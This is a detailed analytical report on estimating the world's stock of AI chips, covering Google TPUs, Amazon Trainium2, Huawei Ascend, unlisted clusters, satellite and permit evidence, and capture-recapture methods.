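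Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates how much Google paid Broadcom and divides by an estimated price:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom accelerators' share × Google's share ÷ average price Google pays

Broadcom earned about $20 billion in revenue from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 2 November. Its executives said that 65% of AI revenue in the third quarter came from custom accelerators, which are chips each made for a particular customer. The rest came from network equipment. If the 65% share held all year, Broadcom earned about $13 billion from custom accelerators.

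Broadcom doesn't disclose how much of its accelerator revenue comes from Google. For 2024, Epoch AI subtracted the $987 million that Meta spent with Broadcom from $8–8.5 billion of accelerator revenue, which left $7–7.5 billion for Google. Meta disclosed its spending because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending rose at the same rate, that spending reached $12–13 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

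The top of that range is hard to believe, because $13 billion is all of Broadcom's accelerator revenue and Broadcom had other customers. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond* lists Broadcom's three existing customers as very likely Google, Meta and ByteDance. About $12 billion or slightly less seems more plausible.

### Building a price from the cost of the parts

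Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from its bill of materials, a list of the parts with the cost of each:

- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Its cost depends on what TSMC charges for a wafer, how many dies fit on one, and how many of those work.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) costs a certain amount per gigabyte, so the estimate needs the chip's memory capacity and the going rate.
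- Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory in one unit.
- Auxiliary costs cover power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

These add up to what a TPU costs Broadcom. To get what Google pays, the estimator has to add Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

If a TPU v7 costs $5,000 to make, Google would pay $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%. Raising the margin from 50% to 65% therefore increases the price by 43%, while Epoch AI's range for the production cost, $4,600–5,500, is only about 20% wide.

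Most of the evidence on the margin comes from remarks by Tan. In early 2024 he said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, which were then around 75%. During 2025 Broadcom said the chips earned less than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On a call in early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50–65%, with a central estimate of about 60%.

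| TPU | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |

In Epoch AI's January 2026 dataset, v6es make up nearly nine-tenths of the TPUs that Google bought in 2025, and the average price across all models is about $4,400. At that price, $12 billion buys about 2.7 million TPUs, and the range of $11–13 billion gives 2.5–3.0 million.

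The mix of models has relatively little effect on the estimated number of chips but a large effect on their total computing power. A million dollars' worth of v6e chips provides about three times as much computing power as a million dollars' worth of v5e chips. Google says little about which model it is making, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts. After such feedback, Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026. It now thinks Google switches from one model to the next quickly, with little overlap, and it lowered the top of its margin range. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5% but its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

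### The disputed price of the v7

One semiconductor research firm, whose prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e closely match Epoch AI's, estimates the v7's price at $8,000. Another analyst estimated $13,000, and The Information reported $12,000. A billion dollars buys 83,000 v7s (about 194,000 H100e) at $12,000 each, or 125,000 (about 291,000 H100e) at $8,000, so using the lower price raises the estimated count by half.

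The lower price looks doubtful. If Epoch AI's production costs are right, Broadcom would earn a margin of 31–43% on a v7 sold for $8,000, below the range that Tan rejected. To support that price, the research firm would need to show that the chip is much cheaper to make than Epoch AI thinks.

The v7's price barely affects the estimate for 2025, because Epoch AI's dataset includes only about 80,000 v7s up to early November of that year. Assuming a price of $8,000 would add about 40,000 chips and raise the year's TPU capacity by about 4%. The v7 went into large-scale production in 2026, so a wrong price would cause a much larger error in that year's count.

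### TPUs in 2026

Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Epoch AI, 2026) that Broadcom, Google's supplier, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000. Capacity grew faster than shipments, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom shipped nearly as much TPU capacity in the third quarter as in the first ten months of 2025.

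An expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* expected Google to deploy 2–3 million TPUs in 2026. UBS forecast shipments of about 3.7 million, according to a news item on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The shipment figures above for the second and third quarters total about 1.3 million. If shipments grew by another 65% in the fourth quarter, and first-quarter shipments were slightly below the second quarter's, the year's total would be about 3 million, the top of the expert's range. For UBS's forecast to be right, shipments in the first and fourth quarters would have to total about 2.4 million.

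Google's new sales of TPUs to other companies are already substantial. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reported that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that these sales will bring in $12 billion in 2026, not counting revenue from cloud rentals.

A TPU now has two prices, the one Google pays Broadcom and the one an outside customer pays Google. Dividing the $12 billion by Broadcom's price of $12,000 would give a million TPUs. That is probably too many, because the $12 billion also covers related software and hardware, and presumably Google's profit. Dividing Broadcom's revenue by Broadcom's price still gives the right count, whoever ends up with the chips.

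But Broadcom's revenue is becoming harder to use. In its September 2026 results, the company forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is more than in all of fiscal 2025. If custom accelerators still bring in 65% of AI revenue, they would account for about $14 billion. That share is reasonable because Tan expects network equipment to grow just as fast, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate attributes around 90% of accelerator revenue to Google, whereas HSBC forecast 78% for 2026. The difference amounts to about 140,000 v7s in a single quarter.

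Google's share will probably keep falling. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tan said that production of OpenAI's own chip and shipments to two other customers would begin in late 2026, and that deliveries on a large order from Meta would start in the second half of 2027.

Google is also adding a supplier, the Taiwanese company MediaTek. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects shipments of 8–9 million TPUs in 2027, with MediaTek supplying 45–50% of them, according to UDN's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*. If he is right, an estimate based only on Broadcom's revenue will miss around 4 million chips that year.

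### Amazon's Trainium2: building sites and a disclosure

Supplier revenue is much less useful for estimating how many chips Amazon builds, because Amazon owns the company that designs them, Annapurna Labs. Marvell and Alchip, the outside firms that help with the design, reportedly earn far less from this work than Broadcom earns from the TPU. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon only about $4,000.

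Epoch AI instead began with buildings. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated how many Trainium2 chips were running at two sites in Indiana and Mississippi, which Amazon built for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier. It then scaled this number up to cover the chips elsewhere:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

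The January 2026 estimate based on this kind of evidence was 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times the "1.4 million chips landed" that Amazon announced on 5 February.

Epoch AI has since published a reworked version of the calculation. It estimates that about 714,000 chips were in Indiana and 320,000 in Mississippi at the end of 2025, or 1.03 million together. Epoch AI assumes that the two sites had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic had 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips, a range it calls a "rough guess". Dividing 1.03 million by the midpoints of both ranges gives a total of 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million.

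| Total Trainium2 | Share at the two sites, if they had 1.03 million |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million (Epoch AI, January 2026) | 41% |
| 1.8 million (midpoints of the reworked ranges) | 58% |
| 1.4 million (Amazon) | 74% |

The original estimate implies that well over half of all Trainium2 chips were outside the two known sites, but if the site count was right, only about a quarter were. Nobody had good evidence about the chips elsewhere. Because the formula divides by both shares, a modest error in each produces a large error in the total.

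The site count may also be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had about 750,000 chips by the middle of 2025. In its corrected timeline, Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, which is also 750,000. Both figures can be right only if nearly every Trainium2 was at those two sites, but SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that Anthropic was using others before the sites opened. Either Amazon received more of its chips early on or the sites had fewer than Epoch AI thought. If the sites had held about 810,000 chips at the end of the year, the midpoint shares would have given exactly Amazon's total.

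Epoch AI gave no interval for its January estimate. It noted in its dataset only that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million, but the true figure was lower, at 1.4 million. Its revised interval includes that figure, near the bottom, but Epoch AI published it after Amazon's disclosure, so it is not much of a test.

An older forecast would have done better. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's reserved packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that 2024 production was about a quarter of 2025's, which gives a total of just under 1.4 million for the two years. One success doesn't prove that the method is reliable, but the forecast covered every Trainium2, wherever Amazon installed it.

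Amazon's own figure is also ambiguous. The company said on its earnings call that it had "landed" over 1.4 million chips, which could mean either delivered or running. The figure also seems to be from early February, not the end of December. The year-end total would be higher if the figure leaves out chips that were delivered but not yet running, and lower if it includes chips that arrived in January. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10%.

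The 1.1-million-chip error amounted to roughly 0.7 million H100e. This was about 5% of the world total Epoch AI was publishing at the time, but it was a very large error in Amazon's own total.

Counts of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, are even less certain. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Amazon produced about 200,000 of them in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds that year, which would mean about a million older ones. This fivefold difference matters less because each older chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated performance, so even a million would make up only around 20% of Amazon's in-house capacity. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3, which came out in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 for that year.

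Amazon has since given another, less useful figure, which includes Nvidia's chips. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud division, said in December 2026 that it installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, as Arthur Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent*. That is about 2.25 million chips a year. Amazon also plans to deploy 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. If it installs them at an even pace and the overall rate stays the same, about 1.25 million of the chips it installs each year would be its own. This is only a rough estimate, because neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

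### Huawei's Ascend: what the analysts count

The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein put 2024 output of the Ascend 910B at 400,000–450,000 chips, while the Financial Times reported 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimates output of about 50,000 of the newer 910C that year.

Estimates for 2025 differ in both the total and the mix of chips. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, mostly 910Cs. Bernstein estimated 700,000, split evenly between the two models, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000. Epoch AI bases its figure of 800,000 on the SemiAnalysis projection. It trusts that projection more because the work behind it is more detailed and the other estimates are known only from press reports.

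| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion rates of about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C, although Huawei's performance ratings are in dispute. SemiAnalysis counts only 15% more chips than Bernstein, but its count implies over 40% more capacity because it includes many more 910Cs. The capacity implied by Bernstein's count falls below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000–620,000 H100e. That interval is probably too narrow, since Bernstein is a respected firm and Epoch AI itself calls its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers "relatively unprincipled".

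The gap between 800,000 and 200,000 is too wide to be ordinary disagreement about the same quantity. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Huawei used many foreign parts. Epoch AI's later study of the company cites a 910C teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled such parts in 2024 and 2025, and used up much of the stock in 2025.

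On this reading both numbers could be right, with about 200,000 chips made from Chinese parts and 600,000 that used foreign ones. The Commerce Department's figure would then be the better guide to what Huawei can make without imports. But these numbers match Epoch AI's split between 910Bs and 910Cs suspiciously well, and the public evidence doesn't establish where the dies in every 910C came from. A world total should use a figure close to 800,000, because a chip with a TSMC die computes just as well.

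For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the memory available to it, since memory is the part in shortest supply. It arrives at 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100e:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories make in quantity.
- 430,000 910Cs, using what remains of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025.
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

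The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which agrees with Epoch AI's total. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's own plan for the 950PR. Excluding chips with foreign memory would reduce the count to around 990,000.

### The designers left out

Epoch AI estimates that all the designers it omits account for at most 10% of the world's stock. It bases this bound on some company research, industry estimates, data on memory and packaging supplies, and what it calls "tacit knowledge", meaning that it would have heard more about a company that had reached the scale of AMD. It hasn't published a calculation, but a rough one supports the bound for the end of 2025, when 10% of the world's stock was about 2 million H100e.

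Meta and ByteDance probably bought their custom chips through Broadcom. Excluding Google's share, Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue was about $1 billion in 2024 and at most $2 billion in 2025. At the v6e's computing power per dollar, $3 billion would have bought about 680,000 H100e. That rate is generous, since most of Meta's chips are weak.

Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. It probably sold far fewer. It had missed a $500 million sales target for Gaudi in 2024, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of related inventory. Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running models quickly, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. That would be about 30,000 H100e if Groq charges roughly what Nvidia does for the same computing power.

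These generous figures add up to a little under 1 million H100e, or about 5% of the stock. Microsoft's Maia chips and those of the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova would have to add more than another million for the total to exceed the bound. Little public information exists about any of them, so nobody can rule this out from published figures. But a million H100e is more than all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide, and it would be surprising if a fleet of that size had gone unnoticed.

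The bound will need checking again as other companies' chips go into production. Broadcom has a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027. That would be about 1.2 million H100e at the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI used for OpenAI's capacity in 2025, and newer chips should provide more per gigawatt. Meta plans 3 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2028. The world's stock is also growing fast, so the omitted designers could add millions of H100e and still stay below 10% of it.

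## Estimating self-hosted and unreported clusters

Sales and production figures give a total for the world's AI chips, but several million H100e of that total have no publicly identified owner. Some of this compute is self-hosted, and some belongs to small cloud companies that publish little. The simplest way to estimate its size is the residual method, which subtracts every known owner's compute from the total:

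unlisted compute = total sold − compute of all named owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of the compute from Nvidia's chips and that xAI owns at least 3%. When it also subtracts its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet and official sales to China, roughly a quarter is left.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does the same subtraction for all chip designers, using Epoch AI's data. It starts from 20.2 million "chips", which matches Epoch AI's total in H100e. Named companies own 15.7 million of these, and unnamed Chinese companies own 1.12 million. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could identify most of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, but they don't show how they got that number.

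### Where the ownership shares come from

Nvidia doesn't publish who ends up with its chips. Its annual report mentions large direct customers without naming them, many of which are server makers. For example, about a fifth of its revenue comes from companies based in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data-centre purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Epoch AI therefore combines analysts' estimates, Nvidia's remarks about groups of customers, and the hyperscalers' capital spending.

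| Company | Bloomberg analysts, to January 2025 (share of all Nvidia revenue) | Omdia, Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 (share of data-centre revenue) | Epoch AI, 2025 (share of data-centre revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | not given | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

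Bloomberg's percentages are lower partly because they are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming cards that hyperscalers presumably don't buy. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so 19% of all revenue is about 21% of data-centre revenue.

Nvidia's remarks are the best evidence for the hyperscalers' combined share, but the group they describe has changed. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, without Meta. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", and its finance chief made clear that she meant the top five, which would include Meta. The earlier figure therefore implies a share of around 60% for all five companies, compared with just over 50% in the later quarter.

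The analysts' 2024 shares for the four cloud companies total only about 42%. To get closer to Nvidia's 50%, Epoch AI raised its 2025 shares for Oracle, Amazon and Google. Oracle's capital spending supports the change. It was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's, and most of it went to equipment because Oracle leases its buildings.

Capital spending matters most for estimating Meta's purchases, because Nvidia's remarks exclude Meta for most of 2025. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia equipment would have been a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely, because AI was driving the increase in spending. At 13%, Meta would have spent about $25 billion with Nvidia, or 35% of its $72 billion in capital spending. But this evidence isn't conclusive. Epoch AI got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft when it tried to estimate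 Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending.

The last step converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If d is the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market, a hyperscaler gets more chips per dollar than the average customer by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, the factor is 1.03–1.06, so a 55% share of revenue corresponds to 57–58% of the chips. Hyperscalers also have no use for the weak chips that Nvidia designed for China, so their share of computing power is a little higher than their share of chips.

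### Why the residual is so uncertain

Suppose the named owners are estimated to have 75% of Nvidia's compute, which leaves a residual of 25%. If their true share is 70%, the true residual is 30%. The 5-point error is about 7% of the named owners' estimated share but 20% of the estimated residual, so the percentage error is three times as large for the residual.

If the 3.36 million H100e are mostly Nvidia chips and make up a quarter of Nvidia's total, that total is about 13.5 million, and each percentage point of it is about 135,000 H100e. If Meta's share applied to the whole stock, the choice between 11% and 13% would change the residual by about 270,000 H100e. Misreading Nvidia's 2025 remarks as including Meta would make the residual more than a million H100e too large.

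Mistakenly assigning two percentage points of Amazon's share to Google doesn't change the residual, which depends only on the total of the named shares. Nvidia's remarks about whole groups are therefore more useful here than analysts' figures for single companies. Nvidia's new revenue line for hyperscalers should reduce errors in that total for newer chips.

Epoch AI calculates the hyperscalers' compute as a share of Nvidia's sales, so that estimate rises or falls with the total. It estimates xAI's and CoreWeave's compute from their data centres. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, those two estimates stay the same and their part of the difference is added to the residual.

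### Listing the clusters

Another approach starts with the clusters themselves. A researcher lists every one that public sources mention, then divides by the fraction of the world's compute the list is thought to cover:

total = compute on the list ÷ coverage

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough public attempt to find individual clusters. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", both in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. They used an OpenAI model to extract names and chip counts from these pages, which gave about 2,500 possible clusters. They then checked these by hand. They also used the Top500 list of supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

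A cluster qualified if it stood on one campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100e. The researchers cut the database from 825 entries to 470 by removing planned systems, possible duplicates, and entries that were too small, too uncertain or spread over several sites.

These clusters contained 1.2 million chips. Public estimates of production added up to 9.6–13.1 million, so the list covered about 9–12% of them.

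| Chip | Public estimate of production | On the list | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPU | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 3% |
| H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1% |
| H20 | 1 million | none | 0% |

Coverage of individual companies varied even more. The list included 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own and 14–25% of Microsoft's, but about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It included 3% of ByteDance's Hoppers and none of Tencent's. Still, the list seems to have covered China as a whole about as well as the United States. Its Chinese clusters accounted for 20% of the 16-bit performance that the research firm IDC estimated for China at the end of 2024, and 10% a year earlier.

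Pilz and colleagues think companies' incentives explain much of this pattern. Nvidia and AMD want to attract buyers, so they publicise their customers' clusters. Google gains little by describing TPUs it keeps for itself, and Chinese companies may want to avoid attention from American regulators.

Applying a single coverage figure to individual owners can therefore give very inaccurate estimates. Average coverage was roughly 15% for the eight companies that Pilz and colleagues checked. Dividing Meta's 149,000 listed H100s by 15% gives almost a million, but the company reportedly had 350,000. The same method gives zero for Apple, although press reports of its server purchases suggest about 180,000.

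Pilz and colleagues also calculated the list's coverage from production estimates, so dividing by it only reproduces those estimates. The list is useful for showing where clusters are and what kinds of organisation own them, but it provides little independent evidence about the total.

In another check, which doesn't depend on chip production, they looked at the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible cluster on their list for about half. If coverage were 50%, the world would have had only 2.4 million chips, at most a quarter of what public production estimates suggest. The clusters behind famous models are a poor sample for measuring coverage because they are much more likely to appear in the news than ordinary ones.

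Other lists have similar gaps. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) catalogued 9,946 data centres of all kinds and could confirm that 181 were built or adapted for AI. It sensibly classifies the rest as unresolved, because a lack of public evidence doesn't show that a building has no AI chips. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts and 10,000–30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Companies that rent out data centre space report their sites systematically, but companies that run data centres for their own use often don't, so self-hosted clusters are among the hardest to find.

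### What satellite images and permits show

Pilz and colleagues' list became Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, which the institute has since replaced with a database of individual data centres. The new database began with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that it covered 15% of the world's AI chips in mid-2026. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of deployed compute, with a 90% interval of 30–79%.

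Epoch AI calculates this coverage from its own sales total, so the circularity remains. The interval is also too wide to be a good basis for a world estimate. The total would be about 40% below the central estimate if the list covers 79%, and about 50% above it if the list covers 30%.

The database is more useful as physical evidence that chips are in place and running. In satellite images, Epoch AI distinguishes a large AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. It found an Amazon site in Mississippi by searching the right county for newly cleared land and comparing the buildings with Amazon's in Indiana.

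The images also provide a rough measure of size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts this to IT power, the electric power of the servers and network equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of server power.

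At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other reference values it had. But it had fitted its model to some of these values, so the real errors are probably larger. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

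Permits are most useful for learning about planned data centres. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number of generators and their power. But some local authorities don't put permits online, plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than they use at their peak.

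Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei owns the chips:

- In October 2023, workers began clearing land in three zones. One zone never got the amount of cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch AI leaves it out.
- By June 2025, the first building was finished, and moving fans had left coloured traces in the satellite image. Epoch AI counted it as running, with 42 megawatts and 19,000 H100e.
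- In March 2026, water vapour was rising from the first building's cooling towers. Another building had towers too, but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI didn't count it until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.
- By August 2026, three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100e.

The images are good evidence for the buildings and their power, but the compute figure depends on assumptions about what is inside. Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e. If the chips were Nvidia's Blackwells, the same power could support about 147,000 H100e, based on the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI uses for Stargate Abilene.

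Estimates of Huawei's production already include the chips at Horinger, so the site adds nothing to the world total. Its 81,000 H100e equal about 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2025 output, so most Ascend chips must be somewhere else.

Images rarely show who owns a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Some large sites are also hard to measure. For example, Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

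Small sites are even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100e, but missed all four smaller ones. At around 1,000 H100e, a site can use the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. The test was small, and a determined analyst might do better, but a few hundred unnoticed sites of 5,000 H100e each would total more than a million H100e.

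Little independent work has checked Epoch AI's readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images to check permits and company statements, but its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used information from it.

### Estimating what no list contains

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many clusters are missing from two lists:

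N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of clusters on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one researcher finds 60 clusters in press reports and another finds 50 in permits, with 30 on both lists. The first list contains 30 of the second list's 50 clusters, or 60%. If the second list is a fair sample of all clusters, the first list contains 60% of them too, so the total is 100. The two lists together name 80, which leaves 20 that neither researcher found.

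Estimating the number of unreported clusters from the overlap between two lists only works if being on one list doesn't make a cluster more likely to be on the other. This assumption is clearly false for AI clusters, because a huge new site attracts journalists, satellite analysts and permit searches all at once.

Suppose the world has 100 large clusters and 900 small ones, and two lists each independently include 80% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each list then has 80 large and 90 small clusters, 170 in all. We would expect 64 large clusters and 9 small ones to be on both lists, so the estimate is 170 × 170 ÷ 73, or about 396. This is far below the true number of 1,000 because the large clusters create so much overlap that the lists look much more complete than they are.

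The error is smaller for compute than for cluster counts, because large clusters hold more of the compute. If a large cluster has 20,000 H100e and a small one has 1,000, the true total is 2.9 million H100e. Using H100e instead of cluster counts in the formula gives 2.2 million, about a quarter too low. Multiplying the 396 clusters by the average size of the listed clusters gives 3.9 million, which is too high because the listed clusters are unusually large.

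Estimating large and small clusters separately would fix the problem in this example, but the estimate for small clusters would depend on only nine clusters that appear on both lists. If only six had appeared on both by chance, the estimated number of small clusters would be 1,350 instead of 900. The method also cannot account for clusters that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a well-hidden military system.

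Failing to match entries causes the opposite error. If the researchers in the first example don't notice that ten clusters appear on both lists under different names, the overlap falls from 30 to 20 and the estimate rises from 100 to 150. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), which used the method on restaurants, cafés and bars, had to discard its first estimate because of duplicates and failed matches. After corrections, about 51% of the places on one list were also on the other, which implied a total of roughly 9,400. AI clusters would be harder to match, since many have no public name and grow in stages. Pilz and colleagues marked 92 of their entries as possible duplicates.

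With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between the lists, but only if the lists overlap enough. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) examines British data on victims of modern slavery, where two of the 15 possible pairs of lists had nobody in common. The two-list formula would divide by zero for either of those pairs.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI clusters. Such an estimate would need two lists compiled independently for the same date, but the public lists draw on many of the same announcements. SemiAnalysis and The Information have private databases that might serve as a second list, but only paying subscribers can see them.

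### Who the unlisted owners are

Most of the compute in the residual probably belongs to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI considers neoclouds the most important owners after the hyperscalers, and thinks they may own most of what remains after subtracting CoreWeave. That is plausible but far from certain. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that is true of computing power, those 15 have less than about 850,000 H100e, or a quarter of the 3.36 million in the residual. For neoclouds to own most of the residual, smaller ones and those in other regions would need at least about 800,000 more.

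Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to sovereign AI, a term it uses for computing projects that governments outside the United States promote to strengthen their countries' AI industries. Companies, often local neoclouds, own most of these projects, so adding them to an estimate for neoclouds would count many chips twice.

Tesla, one of the few self-hosting companies to publish a figure, told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity at the end of September 2025. It doesn't explain how it converts its chips to H100e. Most or all of them are probably Nvidia GPUs, which are already counted in Nvidia's sales. Apple's reported 180,000 H100s, if they exist, are also counted there.

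Governments and universities owned around 150,000 H100e, about 15% of the performance on the list that Pilz and colleagues compiled. Their share of the world's compute is probably well below 15%, because governments publish much more about their clusters than companies do. Trading firms and military agencies are the least visible, and there seems to be no public estimate of their total compute.

| Owner or type of compute | Evidence of size | Already in declared sales? |
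|---|---|---|
| Smaller neoclouds and sovereign projects | Sovereign projects: about 15% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue | Yes |
| Tesla | 120,000 H100e declared | Yes, if the chips are Nvidia's |
| Universities and government laboratories | About 150,000 H100e on one incomplete list | Yes, if the chips are Nvidia's or AMD's |
| Trading firms and military systems | No public total | Yes, unless they design their own chips |
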